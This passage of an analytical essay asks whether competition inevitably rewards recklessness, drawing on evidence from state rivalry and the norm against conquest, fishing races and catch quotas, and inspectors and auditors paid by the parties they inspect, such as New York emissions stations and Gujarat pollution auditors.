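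Rendall therefore measures a state's fitness by its expected influence over international relations. He prefers influence to power because a state can leave its power unused, as the United States largely did between the world wars, and because states also change the world in ways they do not intend. A state also has influence when others imitate it. Napoleonic France used mass nationalism to conquer half of Europe, and Germany copied the idea and later eclipsed France. Rulers do not have to seek influence for this to work. They may fight for God or the nation, as long as their beliefs and institutions last long enough to give the state a steady advantage.

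His main illustration compares Sweden with Prussia. Sweden stopped competing for power after the seventeenth century and enjoyed three centuries of relative tranquillity. Prussia kept competing, became very influential, and formed the core of a Germany that twice tried to dominate Europe and was later partitioned. During a crisis over Morocco in 1911, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, complained that unless Germany took a stronger stand it might as well become a client of Japan, make money in peace and "develop into ninnies". Sweden had more or less taken the option he despised. It was safer, but for most of those three centuries Swedes had little say in how Europe was run.

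Germany's risk-taking eventually did it great harm, but only after generations in which its influence had mostly grown, so a rival watching Prussia in 1871 would have had good reason to copy it. Much of the harm also fell on other people, starting with the Poles, whose state disappeared for more than a century.

The comparison has weaknesses. Sweden was only relatively tranquil, since it lost Finland to Russia in 1809, and geography probably helped it stay out of the Second World War. Like the long life of a firm in Alchian's argument, Prussia's long run of successful gambles is weak evidence without a count of the other states that gambled and lost early.

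Rendall also compares great powers to the people at the high-stakes tables in Monte Carlo. Most of them lose money, but nobody gets to play there without betting heavily. Gambling can be necessary for becoming a great power even if it makes states smaller on average. Suppose a hundred states start at size 1. Fifty never gamble and stay at that size. The other fifty each gamble three times, with a 30% chance of doubling and a 70% chance of halving each time. One gamble multiplies a state's expected size by 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95.

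| Gambles won out of three | Final size | Expected number of the 50 gamblers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 22 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 17 |

The gamblers' combined size falls from 50 to an expected 43, so the cautious states hold 54% of the total. But the only states now larger than they were at the start are about eleven of the gamblers.

Whether gambling raises expected influence depends on how influence grows with size. If a state twice as large has twice the influence, gamblers lose influence on average. If it has four times the influence, each gamble multiplies expected influence by 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 1.375, and after three gambles the average gambler has 2.6 times the influence of a cautious state. Rendall seems to have something like the second case in mind, because he writes that states like Russia do more to shape international relations than all the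 others combined.

However, Rendall's definition of influence includes unintended effects, so a large state that ruins itself and its neighbours in a war counts as very influential. Part of the link between recklessness and influence may therefore come from the definition, and Rendall offers historical examples rather than a measure that could separate recklessness from influence.

Evidence on territory avoids this problem. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) cites a finding by Cederman and colleagues that between 1490 and 1790, European states that had grown through war tended to grow further. This supports the weak selection claim for that period, if readiness to fight is a fair measure of recklessness.

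### Does expansion make states safer?

Realists disagree about whether such expansion is reckless. Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, think it is often prudent. Johnson and Thayer, in *The evolution of offensive realism*, list the five assumptions behind his view: no authority stands above states, all great powers have some ability to attack, no state can be certain what another intends, survival is the primary goal, and great powers act rationally. On this view, a state that cannot know whether its neighbour will attack is safer if it is much stronger than the neighbour, and safest if it dominates the system. It should therefore gain power at its rivals' expense when it can. Mearsheimer even regards Germany's and Japan's attempts to conquer their regions as gambles that made sense in advance, because a regional hegemon would be so secure. Rendall calls it "preposterous"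 to treat Hitler's foreign policy as a rational attempt to make Germany safer.

Defensive realists reply that a state which grows too strong frightens the others into combining against it. Coalitions have repeatedly defeated states that tried to dominate Europe, including Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany. In the worked example, a coalition would raise s, the fraction of the damage that the reckless actor bears itself, because it punishes the aggressor for some of the harm it does to its neighbours. But if coalitions punish aggression so reliably, it is unclear why great powers keep trying it. Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera blame domestic causes such as interest groups, militarism and nationalist myths. Critics object that these explanations are ad hoc because they rely on causes outside realist theory.

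Rendall suggests that the two camps may be right over different lengths of time. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilise resources and gain influence in the 1930s, but later led them into encirclement and defeat. The delay between these gains and the defeat matters for adaptation as well as selection. Italy, for example, joined the war on Germany's side in June 1940, when France was collapsing and aggression appeared to be working.

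Johnson and Thayer offer a different explanation for aggressive states. They describe a community of chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda whose males killed 18 neighbours over ten years and then took their land, enlarging their own territory by more than 20%. Humans also evolved without a higher authority to protect them, and Johnson and Thayer argue that this left people, particularly men, inclined to seek power and fear outsiders. Leaders would then behave as Mearsheimer predicts even without pressure from other states. This might explain why some rulers are always willing to gamble. It does not explain the contrast between Sweden and Prussia, since rulers of both countries would have inherited these traits. Johnson and Thayer add that the same traits can lead people to cooperate and form alliances.

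### Selection among leaders

If competition rewards influence, more states should join an aggressor to share its gains, but many combine against it. Rendall looks to domestic politics for the reason. Waltz had treated competition as acting only on states, but politicians compete too, and the policies that keep them in office may harm their country. Waltz thought that new nuclear states would behave sensibly because "hardy political survivors" like Saddam Hussein would not commit suicide. Rendall answers that if leaders need risky policies to keep support at home, the leaders who survive will be those who adopt them.

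When voters replace a reckless leader with a careful one, that is multilevel selection. The country's conduct changes while its size stays the same, so when Price's equation is applied to countries, the change falls in its second term, along with adaptation. When the equation is applied again inside the country, the same event counts as selection among politicians.

Selection within states and selection between them sometimes favor opposite things. In the early nineteenth century, nationalism made states stronger, but it also threatened hereditary monarchs, who removed or sidelined its advocates. By the end of the century, governments had learned to use nationalism to gain influence both at home and abroad, and Rendall links this change to the two world wars. Selection at home can also reduce both a state's safety and its influence. In Thucydides' account, Athens expanded under Pericles,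 but after his death politicians served their own ambitions, and the city lost the war with Sparta.

Rendall argues that democracy has increasingly made domestic selection favour security. Citizens die in wars and pay taxes to fund them, and most people care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more, so they tend to reward leaders who keep them safe. An autocrat depends on fewer people, who may profit from expansion while others do the fighting. The difference is one of degree, since democracies also fight when the enemy looks weak or when leaders can present the war as defensive. Rendall cites Mearsheimer's complaint that the United States is "addicted to war" and that this led it into follies such as the invasion of Iraq. He also cites research by Mary Caprioli and Peter Trumbore which found that so-called rogue states do not appear to be particularly aggressive.

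He applies the argument to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He thinks that NATO and the European Union threatened Russia's influence far more than its survival, and that the invasion increased Russia's expected influence in the short term but made it less secure. *ISR Forum Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* also calls for more attention to domestic causes and disputes that blaming NATO for the war fairly represents offensive realism.

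If voters make democracies more cautious, more aggressive rivals ought to have driven them out, as some Western hawks feared during the Cold War. Rendall uses a parallel from economics to explain why this did not happen. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argue that workers who own and manage their firm will put its survival ahead of maximum profit, because both their jobs and their savings are at stake. Some evidence suggests that these firms do more to preserve jobs, and perhaps to keep workplaces safe, although economists dispute parts of this. Rosa Luxemburg predicted that worker-managed firms would have to adopt their competitors' exploitative methods or go broke.

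Worker-managed firms are rare, apparently because people seldom start them. Once started, they appear to be about as productive as conventional firms and no more likely to fail. Employees who share in the earnings have a reason to work hard and to see that their colleagues do, so they need less supervision, and taking part in decisions encourages them to share what they know. The economist Gregory Dow concludes that many of these firms survive for decades alongside profit-maximising rivals, probably because these advantages make up for the profit they forgo. Rendall argues that democracies survived in the same way. The Soviet Union tried harder to expand, but the Western democracies were more productive and had more resources to draw on.

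The parallel is good evidence against the inevitability claim. An institution that makes an actor more cautious can also make it more productive, and competition then acts on both effects together. But this protects caution only where it accompanies productivity, so it would not help a cautious dictatorship or a democracy whose economy had fallen behind.

### The rule against conquest

Fazal doubts that democracy explains why so few states have died since 1945. She points out that the number of long-running rivalries between states rose by about 35% after the war. Rendall replies that the number of states grew by a much larger percentage, so the number of such rivalries per state probably fell.

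Fazal's own explanation is that the rules changed. In 1945 governments wrote a ban on taking territory by force into the United Nations Charter, and the United States, much stronger than its allies after the war, backed it. Newly independent countries made similar commitments in the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity. States still competed and sometimes invaded each other. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam did the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978, but neither annexed the country it had invaded. When Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition defeated it and drove it out within months.

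Governments may also have lost interest in conquest for other reasons. Fazal mentions the fear of nuclear war, and trade that lets a country buy resources it might once have seized. If conquest is less worthwhile than it used to be, restraint could survive even if the rule weakened. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter that tests the rule's effect in the developing world alone, does not find the expected fall in deaths among sovereign states after 1945. It finds a fall only among "territorial contenders", which the rule should not have protected because they are not sovereign states.

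The rule has also done harm, because rulers who no longer feared invasion had less reason to build a working state. Fazal gives the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, who could concentrate on enriching himself in Zaire because he did not need a strong army to defend its borders.

In 2022 Fazal wrote that Russia's invasion was the most severe test of the rule against conquest since the Second World War, but she still saw the world as largely united in defending it. By March 2025, in *Conquest Is Back*, she described the rule as "now crumbling" and warned that other powers might be tempted to seize territory if Russia kept Ukrainian land. *Might Unmakes Right* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2025) attributes much of the damage to Donald Trump's threats to use force for territorial claims. The law professor Monica Hakimi argues in a Columbia Law School interview that the ban is at systemic risk because people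 increasingly doubt that the United States would, should or even could defend existing borders. Dirk Moses argues in *The New Politics of Territorial Expansion* that the problem is older, because the rule always conflicted with the duty to prevent genocide and other atrocities.

Others think the rule is sturdier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it "highly resilient", since most states still accept the borders drawn after the Second World War. Schultz estimates that 80% of neighbouring pairs of countries have never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. About 7%, or 24 pairs, have an ongoing dispute that has involved military force or threats in the past twenty years. Neighbours that have gone two decades without a dispute very rarely start a new one, partly because a settled border makes trade and policing easier for both. Schultz worries most about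 a powerful state with wide ambitions, whose early conquests could strengthen it for later ones and attract smaller states hoping for a share. He thinks a general breakdown of settled borders would be the most destabilising outcome but is the least likely.

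## Fishing races and catch quotas

Fishing boats are subject to governments that can enforce rules on them, whereas states have no government above them to enforce the rule against conquest. Since the 1970s coastal countries have controlled fishing up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and their regulators can change how much a crew gains by fishing fast. Fisheries therefore let us test whether new rules can reverse the pressure towards recklessness while competition continues.

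### The race to fish

A common way to protect a fish stock is to limit the total catch and close the season when the fleet reaches the limit. No crew owns any fish until it catches them, so a crew that waits for better weather loses fish to the crews that went out. Economists call this the race to fish.

Suppose a hundred boats each land a tonne a day under a limit of 1,000 tonnes, so that the season lasts ten days. A storm blows for two of those days and one boat stays in port. It ends the season with about 8 tonnes, a fifth less than if it had fished through the storm, while each of the others lands slightly more than 10. If all hundred boats had stayed in port, the season would have lasted two days longer and every boat would still have landed 10 tonnes.

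The race also shortens the season, so a crew that waits out of caution loses a larger share of its catch. According to a federal notice on GovInfo about sablefish, a valuable US West Coast species, every owner has an incentive to buy better gear each year, and high prices draw in new boats. If the boats in the example double their daily catch, the season lasts five days and a crew loses 40% of its fish by making the same two-day wait. Before 1990 the sablefish season usually lasted most of the year. By 1995 it was down to seven days, and in 1996 it lasted five.

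Before 1995, crews raced to catch Alaskan halibut in two or three 24-hour openings a year, known as derbies, according to Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*. The 1992 openings were on June 8 and September 9 (Los Angeles Times, 1992), so a crew that stayed in port for one of them could lose half its halibut for the year. The Pulitzer Center reports that crews sometimes fished through rough weather and overloaded their boats, some of which sank. In Canada, a halibut commissioner told Parliament that the season had shrunk from 60 days to six within about ten years (openparliament.ca). He said the fleet lost nine boats and three people died during one storm, which he remembered as being in 1987.

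Most of this loss was private, since the people who drowned were the ones who had gone out, so it did work against reckless crews. Knapp (2016), in *International Commercial Fishing Management Regime Safety Study*, cites an International Labour Organization estimate that about 80 in every 100,000 fishers (0.08%) die at work each year. In the worked example with firms, the yearly chance of ruin had to be about twelve times as high to cancel a growth advantage of one percentage point. The derbies were surely more dangerous than the world average, but drowning would have had to be far more common to outweigh the advantage reckless crews gained in the race.

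### What individual quotas change

In 1995 Alaska's halibut and sablefish fisheries changed to individual quotas, also called catch shares. Regulators still limit the total catch, but each quota holder has a right to a fixed share of it and can decide when to catch that share. If every boat in the example has a quota of 10 tonnes, a crew that stays in port for two days can still catch its 10 tonnes later.

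The halibut season now runs from March to November, and Knapp writes that deaths and Coast Guard rescues in the fishery fell sharply. *North America's net gains*, by EDF, an environmental group that campaigns for catch shares, reports that rescue missions fell from 33 a year to 10. These declines are weak evidence about caution because the number of halibut boats also fell.

Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, avoided this problem by studying crews' decisions instead of their accidents in the West Coast sablefish fishery, which adopted full individual quotas in 2001. According to KQED, they matched fishing records to weather data to see which trips began on days of high wind. High wind made crews 31% less likely to start a trip when they raced for fish, and 82% less likely under quotas. The yearly rate of fishing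 on windy days fell by 79%. NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016) adds that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87%.

In *A Safer Catch?* (2022), Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan extended the method to eight American fisheries. Their sablefish data run from 1994 to 2012. They counted a departure day as windy if the wind at the port averaged more than 7.5 metres a second, about 27 kilometres an hour, over 24 hours. In the Bering Sea, where crab boats would find that very calm, they used 10 metres a second. They then compared the quota boats with boats that caught sablefish under other rules and had no such sudden change in management. Subtracting the comparison group's change from the quota boats' change removes anything that affected both in the same way, such as a run of stormy years.

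The estimated fall in the rate of windy sablefish trips is about 40% by this method, roughly half the earlier estimate. Both studies find a large fall, but its size is much less certain than its direction.

Pfeiffer and colleagues also estimated how much extra revenue a crew would need to expect before setting out on a windy day. For Atlantic scallop boats, the figure was about $2,300 when anyone could fish. It fell to about $1,500 during a two-year transition, when a fleet-wide quarterly limit encouraged a mild race, and rose to about $6,000 under individual quotas.

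### The same crews behaved differently

The sablefish fleet shrank from 152 boats to 91, so windy trips could have become rarer because reckless crews left, which would be selection. To check, Pfeiffer and colleagues repeated their estimates using only the boats that fished both before and after the change. For sablefish, the results did not differ significantly, so most of the decline in windy trips was adaptation by crews that stayed.

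For six years before the full quotas, each sablefish season began with a short derby and ended with a "mop-up" period in which every boat had its own catch limit. This allows a better test, because the same boats raced and then stopped racing within a single year. The rate of trips in windy weather was about 70% lower during the mop-up periods than during the derbies.

Sablefish crews mostly chose calmer days once they could do so without losing fish, which counts against the idea that the race had filled the fleet with people who were reckless by nature. Fishers do have a reputation for enjoying danger. In *Once Prone To Danger On The High Seas, New System Protects Alaska Fishermen* (Jiang, 2015), Clem Tillion, a 90-year-old who had fished for decades, recalled that young men loved the excitement of the derbies.

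Some selection may have occurred among the scallop boats. Regulators barred many of them at the start of the transition, and Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that the excluded crews had raced harder than the rest. But their estimates of the fall in trips on windy days are almost the same with and without those boats.

### Where quotas did not make fishing safer

Pfeiffer and colleagues found quite different effects in different fisheries.

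| Fishery | Days open per year before quotas | Days open per year after | Change in the rate of windy trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Coast sablefish | 8 | 214 | down about 40% |
| Alaskan snow and tanner crab | 16 | 229 | down roughly half |
| Gulf of Mexico reef fish | 99 for red snapper, 365 for grouper and tilefish | 365 | down about a third |
| Atlantic scallops | 365 | 365 | down about a quarter |
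| Alaskan red king crab | 4.5 | 93 | no significant change |
| West Coast Pacific whiting | 161 | 199 | no significant change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | 365 | 365 | up more than 50% |

The crab estimates lack a proper comparison fishery. The reef fish and groundfish estimates are also less reliable, because those fleets and their comparison fleets may have followed different trends before the change.

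The old rules help explain the groundfish result. Each boat had a catch limit for every two months, which spread fishing over the year, so crews weren't racing before quotas began. Under quotas, they could pack their groundfish trips into fewer days and spend the rest of the year on other species, even if that meant going out in more wind. King crab crews still hurried to finish before the snow crab season, and *Impacts of Rationalization on Exposure to High Winds in Alaska's Crab Fisheries* reports a rise in windy trips for king crab.

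Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith found similarly mixed results in a 2017 *Nature* study of whether catch shares slow the race. They compared each of 39 American catch-share fisheries with a similar fishery that did not adopt them at the same time. Birkenbach explains in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* that crews with catch shares took, on average, about one month longer to land 80% of the year's catch. In a handful of fisheries, the season became more compressed. These tended to be fisheries for the cheaper species where crews catch several kinds of fish, and crews may have rushed to catch those species to leave time for the valuable ones.

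The study measures how long crews took to catch their fish, so it shows only indirectly whether they were safer. Evidence on accidents is mixed. Knapp's 2016 review reports that French scallop crews in the Bay of Saint-Brieuc, who had 45 minutes to fish, had more accidents than crews in and near the Bay of the Seine, who had daily quotas and no time limit. But accident rates stayed fairly high under individual quotas in New England's surf clam fishery, and nationally in Iceland and New Zealand. Iceland's rescue missions later fell by half, between 1991 and 2007, but Icelandic researchers credited much of the drop to a rule that licensed boats to fish only if they had safety equipment and trained crews.

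### Objections to quotas

The most common complaint is about who ends up owning the fish. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* reports that by 2010 the number of people holding Alaskan halibut quota had fallen from 4,829 to 2,772, and the number of halibut boats from 2,057 to 1,090. Newcomers now have to buy a right that the first holders received because of their past fishing. Alaska's regulators tried to limit concentration by restricting how far owners could combine small holdings, and by allowing only original recipients and experienced crew members to buy quota. These rules make it harder for a large company to buy up the fishery, but they also exclude anyone who has not already worked on a boat.

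Handing out quota shares can itself start a race. Regulators often base shares on past catches, so a crew that expects quotas has a reason to catch as much as it can in the years that will count. Knapp reports that this was a concern in the New Zealand case study. The race can also move to other waters. *Spillovers in Regional Fisheries Management* (2014) found that after New England introduced catch shares for groundfish in 2010, fishers in the scheme increased their catches in neighbouring Mid-Atlantic waters.

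All of this depends on a government that can enforce limits. Knapp describes fisheries in Ghana, Malawi, Thailand and the Pacific Islands where authorities could not effectively control the catch or the number of people fishing. Poor coastal communities depleted the fish near the shore, sometimes alongside large industrial vessels that were often fishing illegally. Small boats then had to go farther out to sea, where fishing was more dangerous.

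Quotas are also not always necessary to protect the fish. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives for Western North American Groundfish Fisheries* found that stocks under a single fleet-wide limit generally stayed within their targets too. A well-enforced total limit can therefore protect a fish stock while crews still race for the catch, even in storms.

*Social–ecological timelines to explore human adaptation to coastal change* quotes a Norwegian fisher who thought quotas had weakened an older kind of restraint. He said that before 1990 people stopped when they had enough or when the fishing was bad, but afterwards all he heard was that you must catch your whole quota. One man's memory is weak evidence, but the incentive he describes is real if a crew risks losing its place in the fishery by leaving quota uncaught.

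Despite these objections, I think the sablefish case is one of the better pieces of evidence against the inevitability claim. Crews still competed to catch fish cheaply and sell them at a good price, but they no longer gained by sailing into a storm to get ahead of their rivals. Such a change can be slow, however. Alaska's programme came after fourteen years of deliberation about limiting entry, according to Pautzke and Oliver (1997) in *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program for Sablefish and Halibut Longline Fisheries off Alaska*.

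### Prudent predators

Some biologists think that restraint can also evolve without a regulator. In 1960 the American ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin proposed that predators might evolve to eat less than they could, which would preserve their prey. Critics objected that a greedy animal would out-breed its restrained neighbours while sharing the benefits of their restraint. A researcher who worked on a more recent study in *Ecology Letters* replies in The Conversation that greedy colonies may collapse before they can spread. In the study's models, the predators that prevail are those whose colonies start the most new colonies.

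Suppose a restrained colony lasts thirty years and founds a new one every ten, while a greedy colony founds one every five years but exhausts its prey and dies after ten. The restrained colony leaves three successors and the greedy one two. If free territory is scarce, so that the total number of colonies stays about the same, restraint will spread through multilevel selection, even though greedy animals do better within any one colony.

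The result depends on the colonies staying fairly separate. If greedy migrants enter the restrained colony and their descendants exhaust its prey after fifteen years, that colony leaves only one or two successors and loses its advantage. A greedy colony must also collapse soon enough, because one that lasted twenty years would leave four successors and outcompete the restrained colony. The harm from the collapse must fall mainly on the colony that caused it.

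The article's main example is the lionfish, which invaded reefs in the Gulf of Mexico and ate so much that ecologists feared few other fish would survive. Lionfish numbers then began to fall while their native competitors remained. The author predicts that lionfish will evolve into more restrained predators, but a falling population does not by itself show that the survivors eat less.

He thinks the same process once worked on human societies, when those that exhausted their resources collapsed and left room for more prudent ones. He argues that it can no longer work because people in a connected world can use up resources far from where they live. That seems too strong for a community that depends on its own lagoon, but it fits industrial fishing well. A trawler can deplete the fish off one coast and move to another, while the people who live on the first coast have fewer left to catch.

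## Inspectors who compete for the firms and drivers they inspect

Crews that raced for fish in a storm mostly risked their own lives. When a garage passes a car that should fail its emissions test, the driver saves the cost of a repair, the garage keeps a customer, and the exhaust harms the people who breathe it. Because this loss is external, it doesn't drive lenient garages out of business.

Many inspectors work under the same arrangement, in which the party under inspection chooses the inspector and pays the bill. Suppose that failing a customer who deserves to fail lowers the chance of that customer returning by d, and that a returning customer is worth V. Suppose also that a false pass carries a chance c of a penalty L. Honesty then pays only if

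c × L > d × V

A nearby rival raises d because an unhappy customer can go there instead. The harm to the public appears on neither side, so a harmful false pass is as tempting as a harmless one unless the authorities punish it more often or more severely.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, car dealers and petrol stations to test vehicle emissions, and fixes the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations cannot win customers by charging less, so they have to compete in other ways. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. In these tests the inspector reads the car's own computer, which stores a code when the emission controls malfunction. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the codes beforehand, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks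 incomplete, and a car with too many incomplete checks fails.

Because test records do not show which passes are fraudulent, Bennett and colleagues compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks). They compared cars of the same make and model, and allowed for age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so each one turned slightly more than one in every hundred failures into a pass. The first rival seems to have had about three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising up to the fifth or sixth rival.

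Areas with many stations might have higher pass rates for reasons other than cheating, so Bennett and colleagues looked for specific signs of it. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars up to model year 2000 but only one on newer cars, so erasing a newer car's codes was less likely to help it pass. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Older cars also fail more often, which leaves more room for leniency, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Rivals made no difference to the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely than other drivers to switch stations when there were rivals nearby.

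Another check used 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City police, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates fell by an estimated 0.8 percentage points or so for each additional neighbour. The absence of a rise supports the idea that only stations with customers to lose become more lenient. But the fall is puzzling, because competition does not explain it and it is much larger than the effect of competition.

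Drivers did punish strict stations. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. About 42% of cars returned on average, so a station lost roughly one returning customer for every 22 cars it failed. The test fee is a small part of what such a customer is worth. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, and garages typically keep about half of that as gross margin. Failing a car can bring in an immediate repair job, but the driver can have the car repaired and retested elsewhere.

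The penalties were probably too rare to outweigh this. In 2010 the state revoked 66 testing licences and suspended 109, out of roughly 9,000 stations. Even if every revocation had been for leniency, a station's chance of losing its licence for good that year was about 0.7%.

Still, the measured effect of competition is small. If no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles, about 39,000 more of the 28 million tests would have ended in failure. Earlier studies of an older kind of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. If the lower figure applied to the 28 million tests, about 490,000 of them would have been false passes, and nearby rivals would account for only 8% of those. Some of the rest may come from competition over longer distances, since drivers will travel much further than 0.2 miles for an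 easy test.

Bennett and colleagues suggest that the 39,000 passes could add as much pollution as a million extra cars. But they treat every wrongly passed car as one of the worst 1% on the road, which emit about twenty times the average. Since 7% of cars fail, many of the 39,000 were probably much cleaner than the worst 1%.

New stations responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the race to the bottom. By their estimates, though, new stations were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals nearby, and only 6% of stations had that many. With no rivals nearby, new stations had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than established ones.

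About 40% of new stations closed or stopped testing within a year, and another 34% did so in the second year. That turnover was high enough for selection to have removed the strict stations, but the study does not test whether strict stations were more likely to leave. Adaptation has better support, because Pierce and Snyder had earlier found that inspectors who changed jobs took on the pass rate of their new station. Bennett and colleagues also warn that their results do not prove that competition caused the leniency, since stations choose where to open.

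### Credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay, and a better rating lets them borrow more cheaply. For a long time two agencies, Moody's and S&P, dominated the business. Politicians and regulators repeatedly called for more competition, and competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older agencies' ratings rose as Fitch grew. The ratings also became worse at predicting default and less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded.

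Economists disagree about how to interpret this. An agency whose ratings prove worthless may lose the investors who rely on them, so its reputation gives it a reason to stay strict. Fitch may also have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the question with controls for this kind of problem. But agencies paid by issuers have a conflict of interest with or without competition from Fitch. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

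### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The New York study cannot show whether the same stations would have been stricter under a different system, because nobody changed how drivers chose their inspectors. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, the pollution regulator let a team of economists test one. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants likely to cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit, which most of them bought from private firms. The scheme's written safeguards barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the Gujarat Pollution Control Board to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

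Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors must therefore have invented some of their readings. The manufacturers went to court to end the audits, complaining that the board never used them. The board had ignored the reports because it thought they were inaccurate. Pande (2016), in a Harvard teaching case, recounts that the High Court ruled against the manufacturers in 2010 and told the board to act on the reports.

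Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half kept the old system, and the other half got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
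- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system. For particulates, one of the main air pollutants, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The re-checks found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in the band. An auditor can write down a reading without measuring anything, and a reading just under the limit looks more believable than a very low one.

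Across all pollutants, the new system removed most of the false reports:

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants that chose their own auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Some cheating continued, since auditors under the new system still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the particulate limit, while re-checks found only 14% there.

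### The same auditors under both systems

The new system changed how individual audit firms behaved, so attracting more honest auditors does not fully explain its effect. Some firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it, compared with a difference of 15 points across all audit firms.

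The evidence is weaker when auditors' readings are compared with the re-checks. On that measure, the new system raised reported pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, the estimate fell to 0.15, which could be due to chance. Together, the results still suggest that adaptation accounted for most of the change, as it did among the sablefish crews. An auditor who invented readings for one client often reported accurately on another in the same season.

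It is harder to say which part of the new system mattered most, because the plants got all of it at once except the bonuses, which started later. When the bonuses began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants with assigned auditors, with no such jump at the other plants. Something else could have changed at the same time, but this is reasonable evidence that the bonuses helped. They cannot explain everything, because auditors under the new system were already reporting higher pollution from the start of the first year.

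There is also tentative evidence that re-checks alone improved audits. When the colleges began re-checking plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client re-checked reported more accurately at those plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them.

Higher pay alone would probably have done little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring anything, while the new system paid only about 21,000 more than the old price. Without the re-checks, the average auditor would have done better to keep the extra money and continue inventing readings. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors would still have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency. And if plants had still been able to bargain over the price, even an assigned auditor might not have been able to afford the measurements.

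The reform partly supports the inevitability claim, since it ended auditors' competition for clients instead of making that competition safer. But the bonuses made auditors compete again, because each auditor's pay depended on how its accuracy ranked among the others'. They were now rewarded for agreeing with the re-checks instead of for pleasing the plants.

### Did the plants pollute less?

Accurate reports protect the public only if somebody acts on them. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than in the comparison group. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increase the estimate. Limiting the influence of the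 highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. This may be because plants slightly over a limit had little reason to fear an honest report. When inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

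Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and had benefits of $7,300, but they warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions. They also note that the trial lasted only two years, and that over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might collude with the auditors.

### From a trial to a rule

The Indian policy blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than ones whom the plants choose and pay. He pointed out that some Indian states already assigned inspectors at random for small projects such as school buildings. But he thought the trial had helped overcome resistance within the board. Evidence of a conflict of interest is often not enough to overcome such resistance. In 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour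 of making companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

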